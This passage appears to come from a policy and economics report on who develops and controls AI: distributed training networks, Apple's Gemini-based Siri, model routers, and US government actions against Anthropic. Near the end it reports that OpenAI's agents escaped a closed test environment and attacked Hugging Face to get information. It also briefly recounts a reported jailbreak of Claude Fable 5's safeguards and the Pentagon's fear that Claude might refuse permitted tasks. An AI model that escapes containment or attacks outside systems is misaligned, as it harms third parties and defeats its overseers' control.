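A network that anyone can join may also be less distributed than it looks. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of retaining authority over the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Bittensor's token fell 15%. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Covenant AI also accused Steeves of suspending its payments, and that he said he had no power to do so.

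Token rewards do not guarantee useful work either. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examined Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose promoters claimed it turned mining into AI work, and found that the standard mining software appeared to contain no code for running AI. The researchers spent $5.70 renting gaming cards for about eight hours and earned tokens worth less than $1.

### Why spare hardware may not be cheap

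People who rent out a computer they already own still have to pay for its electricity. An RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, uses $40 to $50 of electricity a month when running constantly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. Salad, a company that rents out people's graphics cards, charges customers as little as $0.02 an hour, or about $15 a month, and keeps part of that. Owners of better cards presumably earn more, but the owner of a 4090 would have to earn at least three times what the lowest rate pays just to cover the electricity.

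Scattered machines also accomplish less. For the same amount of computing, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised group of H100s, so scattered computing would have to be at least 37% cheaper to match the H100s on cost. One copy of Orion-100B runs on chips that rent for $20 an hour in total, against $50 for a participant in Covenant-72B, and Cruz argues that this makes his approach cheap. At Nvidia's rated speeds, however, the $50 set does about 3.6 times as much arithmetic, which makes it cheaper per calculation. Cruz's approach mainly makes it easier to join, since a person can contribute a single chip for $1.25 an hour.

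The best chips are unlikely to be spare while AI companies are short of them. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, more than 98% of them outside the largest data centre. But an owner with unused H100s could rent them to a company like Anthropic, so a project training a model over the internet would have to pay as much or use older chips that such companies do not want.

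The network would also need a way to earn money from the finished model. If it publishes the weights, people who contributed nothing benefit as much as those who did. Avraham and colleagues hope to avoid this by giving each participant only one stage of the model, so that nobody can take the complete model. The network could then sell access and share the income. In the Pluralis-8B run, though, the company's own services saved copies of the model's state, which the company could presumably use to reassemble the complete model. Customers would also have to prefer the network's model to the much stronger ones that Chinese companies publish for free.

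### What would help such projects compete

A surplus of chips would help, because owners would accept lower rents. A further shift towards reinforcement learning would also help, because much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which machines can do separately, sending back only the results. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. But machines that generate attempts still need regular copies of the latest model, and a frontier model is far too large for a home computer.

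Universities and governments with their own data centres are better placed than hobbyists to train a model together. They could keep their machines and sensitive data on site, exchange only model updates, and pay for a shared model without having to sell it. If they combined enough chips to train a frontier model, regulators would have a harder job because, as Kryś and colleagues note, a few large data centres are easier to detect than many smaller ones. The partners would also have to agree beforehand on who could use the finished model, because any partner with a full copy could keep using it after leaving.

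## What buyers ask for: cloud assistants and models on the phone

People can run a model on their own phone or computer without helping to train it. Apple's AI service handles simpler requests on the customer's device and sends harder ones to data centres, but Apple developed the models for both with Google's technology. An AI product can therefore run on a very large number of devices and still depend on a central developer.

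### Apple's agreement with Google

Apple planned to release a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, in 2025, but delayed it because the first design was not good enough. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. *Apple teams up with Google Gemini for AI-powered Siri* (Duffy, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Apple had also considered OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg later reported that Apple preferred Google to Anthropic largely because of the financial terms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Apple Selects Google's Gemini For New AI-Powered Siri*.

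Neither Apple nor Google has disclosed the price. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, and Expansión's *No es Gemini* (2026) repeats the figure as fact. A widely quoted figure of $5 billion is one investment analyst's estimate, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). If $1 billion a year is about right, Apple pays Google each year roughly what Anthropic spends each month on computing for training, research and internal use.

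Apple says its new models are not Gemini. It used Google's technology to develop them but does not run the models Google offers to the public. Reports differ on what Google contributed. Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* refers to techniques from Google's frontier models, while MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* refers to data from those models. If Apple trained its models on Gemini's answers, it distilled Gemini with Google's permission and would need access to a frontier model again for each new generation.

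Apple released the software on 14 September 2026. The new assistant, Siri AI, is still in beta, and users have to join a waiting list. It launched in English and added five more languages in October. Apple has not launched it in China, where the company is still dealing with regulators, and left iPhones in the European Union out of the initial release, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026).

### Splitting the work between phone and data centre

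Apple developed five models from a common starting point. The names below are Apple's own.

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | the customer's device | everyday text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | Apple's most capable devices | voices, dictation and other tasks |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple chips in data centres | most requests that leave the device |
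| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple chips in data centres | making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | complex reasoning and tasks with several steps |

The 20-billion-parameter model would take up 10 GB at four bits per parameter, too much for a phone's working memory. Apple stores it in flash memory, where the phone also keeps photos, and loads only the parts a request needs, 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Flash is too slow to supply different parts for every token, so the model selects its parts when it first reads the request and changes them only occasionally while it writes the answer.

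Apple told Expansión that it had designed the system to handle about 60% of requests on the device. This figure counts requests rather than computing, and the other 40% are the harder ones. When a request goes to a data centre, Apple says it deletes the data afterwards and that nobody, including Apple, can read it. It makes the same promise for the machines in Google's data centres.

Handling some requests on the phone also saves Apple money. TechRadar's *Apple's new Siri AI isn't going to be unlimited* quotes its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, as saying that requests handled on the device had "No real costs", whereas those sent to servers had "some inference costs". Apple sets daily limits on some server features and plans to sell extra capacity to heavy users. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple charges the server costs to its services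 business, the most profitable part of the company.

### Why shared chips make cheap tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the whole model from memory. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second. If the model takes up 30 GB, the chip can read it about 110 times a second, so a single user gets about 110 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time, waiting for data.

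A data centre uses this idle capacity by batching, which means answering many users at once. Each time the chip reads the model, it calculates the next token for every user in the batch. But the chip must also store and read intermediate results for each conversation, which limits the gain. The next table assumes that each conversation needs 0.5 GB for these results and that the chip costs $3 an hour to rent.

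| Users at once | GB read per token for each user | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 110 | 110 | $7.59 |
| 10 | 35 | 96 | 957 | $0.87 |
| 60 | 60 | 56 | 3,350 | $0.25 |
| 100 | 80 | 42 | 4,188 | $0.20 |

A hundred users would fill the chip's 80 GB of memory. The cost per token falls by 97% from the first row to the last, and each user still receives text much faster than anyone can read it.

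A phone cannot share its work in this way because it has only one owner. At four bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB. A phone that reads 50 GB per second from memory can produce about 33 tokens per second, which is fast enough for conversation. However, the model is idle for most of the day, so hardware bought only to run AI would cost far more per token in a phone than in a data centre.

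But people buy phones for other reasons, and the remaining cost is mostly electricity. If the phone draws 5 watts while it works, a million tokens take a little over eight hours and use about 42 watt-hours, which costs less than a cent at ordinary household prices. This supports Parekh's remark. The customer notices the battery drain, because a million tokens would empty a typical phone about three times.

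Batching explains why people share data centres but does little to explain why one company should own them all. In the table, serving ten users at once cuts the cost by almost 90%, and going from 60 to 100 saves only another five cents per million tokens. A medium-sized supplier, or a large office with its own machine, can therefore get most of the saving. The largest models need more users because they are divided among many chips, but a supplier with millions of customers has far more than enough.

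### What keeps people with one assistant

Most people would rather not choose a model for each question. With a general assistant they learn one way of working, and they don't have to know whether a question is legal, medical or mathematical before asking it. ChatGPT has benefited most from this preference. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used it every week.

Apple also starts with a large audience, since Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day. Apple has not said how many of these go to Siri AI rather than to the older features. *Personne n'utilise Siri ?*, by Laurence, compares this total with the same daily number that Axios reported for ChatGPT, apparently in July 2025. The match does not show that people use the two equally, because many people ask Siri to set a timer and ChatGPT to write a letter.

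Quality also attracts people to the assistant with the best model, though perhaps less than model rankings suggest. In Apple's tests, overall satisfaction with text answers was only about 10% higher for its most capable cloud model than for its standard cloud model, so a model below the frontier may be good enough for many everyday requests. Apple's own graders rated the answers, and the published results don't include a comparison with ChatGPT or Gemini.

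An assistant also becomes harder to leave as it learns about its user. Someone who leaves ChatGPT may have to explain their work and preferences again to another company's model. Siri AI, however, can search a person's messages, emails and photos through an index that Apple controls, so Apple could replace Google's technology without making its customers start again. Korinek and Vipra expected customer inertia to protect leading AI developers, but in this case it would protect the phone maker.

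### Why some buyers want several systems

Privacy is an obvious reason to run AI on one's own machine. In a 2026 Menlo Ventures survey reported by Observer, 76% of American adults who do not use AI cited privacy concerns. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the figure excludes people who already use AI, many of whom send personal questions to a distant company every day. Organisations can be stricter. To control how employees used AI, Sweden's Government Offices restricted browser access to ChatGPT and Claude on work computers but let some employees use the same models through an approved platform, so they did not need a model of their own.

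Running a model locally also avoids delays. A robot or a voice assistant may need to respond within a tenth of a second, and *BaseRT* (2026) argues that local models can do this because network delays and other users' requests do not slow them down. They also keep working when a cloud service fails. A companion *BaseRT* paper (2026) cites research in which local models answered a substantial share of common questions as accurately as cloud models and used much less energy. Both papers present software that their authors built for running models on Apple computers, so the authors have a reason to emphasise these advantages.

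Companies that need a stronger model than a phone can run may buy their own shared machine. In October 2026 Apple and Meta announced that they had jointly run Meta's largest open-weight model on two Mac Studio desktop computers. PYMNTS's *Apple, Meta Team Up to Put Big AI on Desktops* (2026) names the legal software firm Harvey and the bank PNC among companies looking for lower AI bills and more control over their data. The model has 816 billion parameters, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet relaying an Axios report, and Meta does not see what people type into it. At four bits per parameter it would fill about 408 GB of memory. Individuals will rarely need such a setup, but an office could share the cost and gain from batching.

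Other buyers use several cloud models because they fear depending on one supplier. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said their company used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. The sample was small and the firm invests in AI companies, but large technology companies such as Microsoft also use more than one supplier. Apple told CNBC that its agreement with Google would not change its existing one with OpenAI, which let Siri pass some questions to ChatGPT.

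### Routers and specialised models

Using several models is inconvenient if someone has to choose between them each time. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose automating the choice. In their system, programs called judges first rate each model on qualities such as accuracy, legality or freedom from bias. A router then sends each question to a model that suits both the question and the user's preferences. A legal question might go to a model trained on recent cases and a simple sum to a very cheap one. The user would still see a single assistant, but thousands of developers could compete to supply the models behind it.

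Most of the paper's ten authors work at Martian, which builds routers, but the barrier they describe for small developers is real. A company with the best model for tax law struggles to reach customers who use one general assistant for everything. If a router could detect the model's advantage, the company would not need its own assistant or brand.

A router can also save money without any specialised models. Suppose that a task costs $5 with an expensive model and $0.44 with a cheap one, as in the earlier comparison of Claude Fable 5 with GLM-5.2. Suppose also that both models can do 70% of tasks but only the expensive one can do the rest. If the router wrongly sends a tenth of the hard tasks to the cheap model, the average cost is

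0.73 × $0.44 + 0.27 × $5 ≈ $1.67.

The router saves $3.33 per task, but 3% of tasks fail. It is worth using unless a failure costs more than $3.33/0.03, or about $111.

Tests of real routers have found large savings, though the size depends heavily on the questions. Ong and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between OpenAI's GPT-4 and a much cheaper model. While keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance, their best routers cut costs by more than 85% on a test of conversation and by 35% on a test of school mathematics. Both models came from general-purpose developers, so the experiment is better evidence for routing than for specialisation.

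Quirke and colleagues also appeal to the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two people can produce more by specialising even if one of them is better at everything. This works because the better worker's time is limited. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, since she can spend that time on a case. An AI developer can run more copies of its best model, so it doesn't have to choose between tasks in the same way. But chips are scarce, so a small model that does the job with fewer of them is still worth having. Ricardo's argument then becomes a reason for buyers to use the cheapest adequate model, which might well come from the same company.

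Combining several models can also improve accuracy if their errors are independent. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the other two judges add nothing but cost. Models trained on similar text, or derived from the same open-weight model, are likely to share some of their mistakes.

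AI agents are another use for small models, because much of an agent's work consists of narrow steps such as extracting a date or filling in a form. Researchers at Nvidia led by Peter Belcak argued in *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small models could handle many of these steps, and estimated that they could replace large models in 40% to 70% of calls in three open-source agents. These estimates were judgments from case studies, and the researchers did not test the agents with small models substituted.

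Small errors can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 independent steps and a large model gets each one right 99.5% of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 90% of the time. If a small model with 98% accuracy takes over 12 of the steps, the success rate falls to about 75%. A small model trained for those 12 steps could plausibly match the large model's accuracy, in which case the success rate would not fall. An agent's developer therefore has to test each step separately. Maintaining a dozen small models may also cost more in engineers' time than it saves in computing.

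Even a successful router does not necessarily spread power widely, because its owner decides which models receive questions and can favour its own. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that chose between OpenAI's own models. Siri AI likewise directs requests among models that Apple developed. Both companies route requests without letting outsiders' models compete for them, and customers who care mainly about convenience have little reason to object.

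### Who trains the underlying model

Demand for models on phones has created little demand for new frontier developers. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), phones became able to run useful language models mainly because small models improved, and flagship phones can now handle models of about 4 billion parameters. But its examples of such models come from Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, which can spread the cost of research over many products and use their large models to help train small ones. A person who runs a model on their phone for privacy may therefore be using one made by a company that also runs a huge cloud service.

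Apple's customers did not choose Google either, because Apple chose the technology supplier for everyone who bought an iPhone. Apple has more than 2 billion devices in use, although only the newer ones can run Siri AI, so a few such decisions could affect the balance between AI developers more than millions of individual choices. This scale also lets Apple negotiate with Google in a way that a single customer cannot.

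Apple's position would be much weaker if only Google had a good enough model. Apple was able to compare offers in 2025 because investors and other customers were paying to keep OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier. It could try to train a frontier model itself, and its research and development spending across all products rose by about 32% to $45.8 billion in its latest financial year. But it spent only $9 billion in cash on property and equipment, whereas Meta expects capital expenditure of at least $135 billion in 2026. Although the Apple and Meta figures cover different periods and include much besides AI, Apple has evidently not built data centres on the scale of the companies that train the largest models.

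## Public money and government control in the United States since 2025

Like Apple, the US government mostly buys advanced AI from private companies instead of developing its own. But it can also forbid a company to sell a model, exclude the company from government work, or order it to put military needs first. The Trump administration has used or threatened to use each of these powers, mostly against Anthropic, but it has not taken over a developer or set out to build a frontier model itself.

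### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), put the Department of Energy in charge. The department had to build a platform where scientists could find computing power, federal research data and AI tools in one place. It also had to train models for particular sciences and create AI agents that could test hypotheses and run parts of an experiment.

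The order did not provide funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget and came after large cuts to federal research grants. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem, and this requirement was "subject to available appropriations".

Funding for the Genesis Mission followed on 22 July 2026, when more than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion between them, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 20 agencies. The Defense Department expected to contribute over $200 million in the 2026 financial year and more than $1.3 billion in the next. The National Science Foundation announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets that AI can use. Agencies already paid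 for much research in these fields, so some of the $5 billion may be existing money relabelled. Even if all of it is new, it is about a tenth of what OpenAI alone committed to computing for 2026.

The mission has 33 official challenges. In one, the Department of Veterans Affairs will use health records and genetic data to train models that detect disease earlier. In another, the Defense Department and the nuclear weapons agency will use AI to speed up the design and testing of weapons components.

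FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the Energy Department has also made 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, worth $250 million of a $293 million programme. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. If that comes out of the $250 million, the other 277 awards average less than $700,000, which is enough for a small research team but far too little to train a frontier model. Companies were the largest group of winners, ahead of universities and national laboratories. In October, the department announced another $159 million for 12 larger projects.

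Award winners can use commercial AI through the platform's Model Access Gateway. "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working," the department said in a demonstration video. Scientists can therefore choose between suppliers without negotiating a contract with any of them.

Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the mission on 8 October. MeriTalk lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Six others promised between $50 million and $100 million each. The pledges probably cost the companies less than their stated value. For example, if Anthropic valued its $150 million at ordinary prices, the computing would cost it about $22 million at its usual margin. The cost would be higher if the company had to turn away paying customers to free the chips. In return, the companies get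 to introduce thousands of scientists to their products.

### Why Genesis is not a Manhattan Project

In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the main plants and was the only customer, and all the work had one purpose. The Genesis Mission pays hundreds of teams to pursue 33 goals, often with models that private companies developed for other customers. The models it trains itself are for specialised jobs, such as predicting disease from medical records. The order does not instruct the department to build AGI or compete with OpenAI.

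Genesis researchers can switch to better commercial models as they appear, so the mission avoids the problem that Japan's Fifth Generation project had with its hardware. The mission also slightly supports distributed development by spreading demand among several suppliers.

Access to the platform is more centralised. Under the order, the department vets users and sets the rules for data and security. It presumably also decides which models the gateway offers. If thousands of researchers depended on the gateway, that choice could matter to smaller developers, just as a phone maker's choice of AI supplier does. The sums are currently too small to make much difference to a company like Anthropic.

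### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. Negotiations broke down in February 2026.

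During the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. The law suits a factory that already makes what the military needs. It is much less clear that the government could use it to make a developer retrain a model or remove restrictions. Hegseth punished the company in another way, so no court had to decide that question.

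On 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) identifies the legal basis as a military purchasing statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and notes that the government had historically reserved the label for foreign adversaries. Treating Claude as a danger is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat of an order under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated it as essential to the military.

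The contract was worth at most about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate at the end of 2025, so losing it would not have hurt the company much. But the designation also required military contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the Pentagon, and they supply much of Anthropic's computing. Taken literally, the requirement could have left the company without enough hardware to operate. Because so few companies own the hardware, a government can put great pressure on a developer through its suppliers alone.

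Anthropic sued, and the courts gave each side part of what it wanted:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures.
- On 27 August, she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond. However, Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that the ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and that it planned to stop using Claude by 30 September.
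- On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy it.

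Appeals court judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and the contract allowed. The court did not doubt the company's good intentions. This reasoning could apply to almost any commercial developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. Thirteen days after the ruling, the White House announced the company's $150 million pledge to the Genesis Mission, in which the Pentagon is a partner.

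### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government's next action against Anthropic affected many more people. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the company's most capable models. Fable had extra safeguards against misuse, particularly in cyberattacks, so that Anthropic could sell it to the public. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

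The two sides disagreed about the reason. Amazon had reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so even if its report was right, a rival's evidence can help to close down a product.

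The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which applies when a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Officials used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

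The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet applied the order to all foreigners. The essay also doubts that using a model counts as exporting it. Users receive answers but never see the model's weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules also do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens the reply Commerce could make, that foreign competitors can copy a model's abilities through distillation.

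Rozenshtein finds the order at least plausible on its face, because export rules cover information needed to develop controlled products, and some of a model's answers might count as such information. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. A customer's lawsuit or a law from Congress could settle the question, and a legal technology company sued on 23 June.

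The government first let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. In exchange for the lifting of the controls, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The government thus gained some influence over future models in 18 days, without buying a share in the company or passing a law.

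OpenAI accepted similar limits without a formal order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that, at the White House's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI objected to such requests becoming routine. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to take part after seeing a rival lose its best product overnight.

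These controls left development in private hands but gave Washington some control over use. They also gave foreign governments and businesses a reason to look for alternatives. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and used it to argue for sovereign AI. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks the damage to allies was not deliberate and that nobody in Washington had seriously considered it. Affected countries might pay for their own models or choose open-weight ones, which Washington cannot switch off. Tighter American control could therefore make development more distributed worldwide.

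### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI and does not imply that it is smarter than people. The companies promised to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible. The accord is voluntary, and Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a way for the industry to police itself. It gives the government no new power and sets no legal penalty for companies that break their promises.

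Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the task force would leave companies mainly responsible for managing risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. But it will consider whether to make AI laboratories report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. After the 120 days, the White House could extend the task force's work or hand it to a permanent agency.

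The administration's stated concern about competition is mainly that other countries, above all China, might overtake the United States. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said. The task force must examine the dangers of too much regulation as well as those of AI. This concern is separate from how many leading developers the United States has, and being first does not obviously require more than one. The task force could also examine competition among American developers, since one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law.

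The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will work with Clayton's group and coordinate investigations and court cases involving AI, concentrating on misuse by foreign states and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Todd Blanche, as promising that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators". Democrats in Congress have criticised the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a legal basis. Their gains in the November elections put them in a better position to investigate it or propose a statute.

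### Why the government has little need to own a developer

A government that can buy AI and restrict its sale already has much of the control that ownership would give it. Suppose that full control of a frontier developer would be worth *V* a year to the government, and that contracts and regulation already provide a share *s* of this value. If owning the developer would cost an extra *C* a year, ownership is worthwhile only when

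(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C*.

At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's research and overheads cost about $23 billion a year, which gives a rough value for *C*.

| Share of the value the government already has | Value of full control needed to justify ownership |
|---|---|
| 90% | $230 billion a year |
| 50% | $46 billion a year |
| 10% | $26 billion a year |

A state-owned developer could recover some of its costs by selling to the public. But the government would first have to acquire the company, and the US Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation for private property it takes. Anthropic's market value of $1.8 trillion is about 360 times the agencies' commitment to the Genesis Mission.

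Competition between developers raises *s*. The Pentagon could give up Claude because other companies sold models that could do much of the same work. Like Apple, a government with several suppliers can get most of what it wants by switching between them, so distributed development weakens the case for a state takeover.

Restricting AI companies costs the government little because the companies bear most of the expense. However, a restriction can only stop a company from doing something. The Commerce Department could take Fable off the market with a letter, but making Anthropic build a better model for the Pentagon would have required the power to compel, which the government has threatened to use but not tested. Even a successful order might produce poor work, because researchers who disagreed with it could resign.

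### Why it might still take over

The calculation changes if AI becomes much more important to national security. On the day the government lifted the controls on Fable, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Private contractors build and maintain US nuclear weapons, but the government would not let them own the weapons and decide when the military could use them. If officials came to see frontier AI in the same way, *V* might rise far above any figure in the table.

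The government's existing control could also become less effective. Katsas accepted that a supplier might build its own restrictions into a model, and the military cannot easily check for this from outside. As AI takes on more military work, officials may trust contracts less. In the table, a fall in *s* from 90% to 50% makes ownership worthwhile at a fifth of the previous value. Leicht, writing about American allies without a frontier developer, argues that if the best systems become powerful enough to threaten a state's monopoly on force, a country must either own one or be at the mercy of those who do. Officials in Washington could reach a similar conclusion about American companies.

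A president who wanted to take over an AI developer would probably need a new law or a much broader reading of an old one. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A takeover could also slow the work the government wanted to secure. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting ban on foreign employees' access to models would make it hard for American companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on, and strict military secrecy could have the same effect.

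The government may find it easier to take control gradually. It could turn voluntary testing into a condition of release, then require companies to follow its security rules, and eventually decide which customers they may serve. Private investors would still own the developers and pay for their research, but the state would control how people used the results. A full takeover would become more tempting if only one American developer remained at the frontier, because officials who fell out with that company would have no comparable supplier.

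## Proposals for a single Western or international project

Some people think the US government is wrong to leave the development of AGI to several private companies. They want a single project instead, but disagree about who should own it. Proposals include an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, a treaty organisation in which allies would vote, and a project for countries that no longer trust the US government.

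### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military purchasing. Despite the programme's name, several companies could have shared the contracts, so there might still have been more than one developer, with the government in charge as the single customer.

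The commission did not define its goal precisely. It described AGI as at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could match most professionals and still do worse than the best mathematicians, so contractors would have needed to know which standard to meet. Critics said that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI.

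The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because AI executives face fewer checks than a president does. An essay in War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs, notes that a president alone can order a nuclear launch, and that the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might help someone harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while an AI executive answers mainly to investors. The essay therefore argues for binding rules on all developers, which would not require a state project.

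Another difference is that armed forces guard every warhead, whereas AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. A government that locked AGI away like a warhead would lose most of AGI's economic value, and one that sold access would face the same risk of misuse as the companies do now. Unlike warheads, AI systems can also escape on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task.

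The Manhattan Project also had almost no existing industry to absorb. An AGI project would have to hire, merge or shut down companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and it could lose many of their researchers.

### From a shareholding to nationalisation

On 28 February 2026, Sam Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", while defending OpenAI's new contract with the Pentagon in a public question session. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he immediately added that this did not seem very likely. Altman had long been sympathetic to the idea, but he was not offering to sell OpenAI. He also said that he feared both AI companies that acted as if they had more power than the government and a government that approved of domestic mass surveillance.

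Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to the military. In March he warned that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took people's office jobs and also refused to help the armed forces, Futurism reports. By September he was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the state's help to escape copyright claims and secure their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Neither company has called for nationalisation, and Karp's business would benefit if the military relied less on them.

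The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major revolution in information technology has led to calls for central political control, in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

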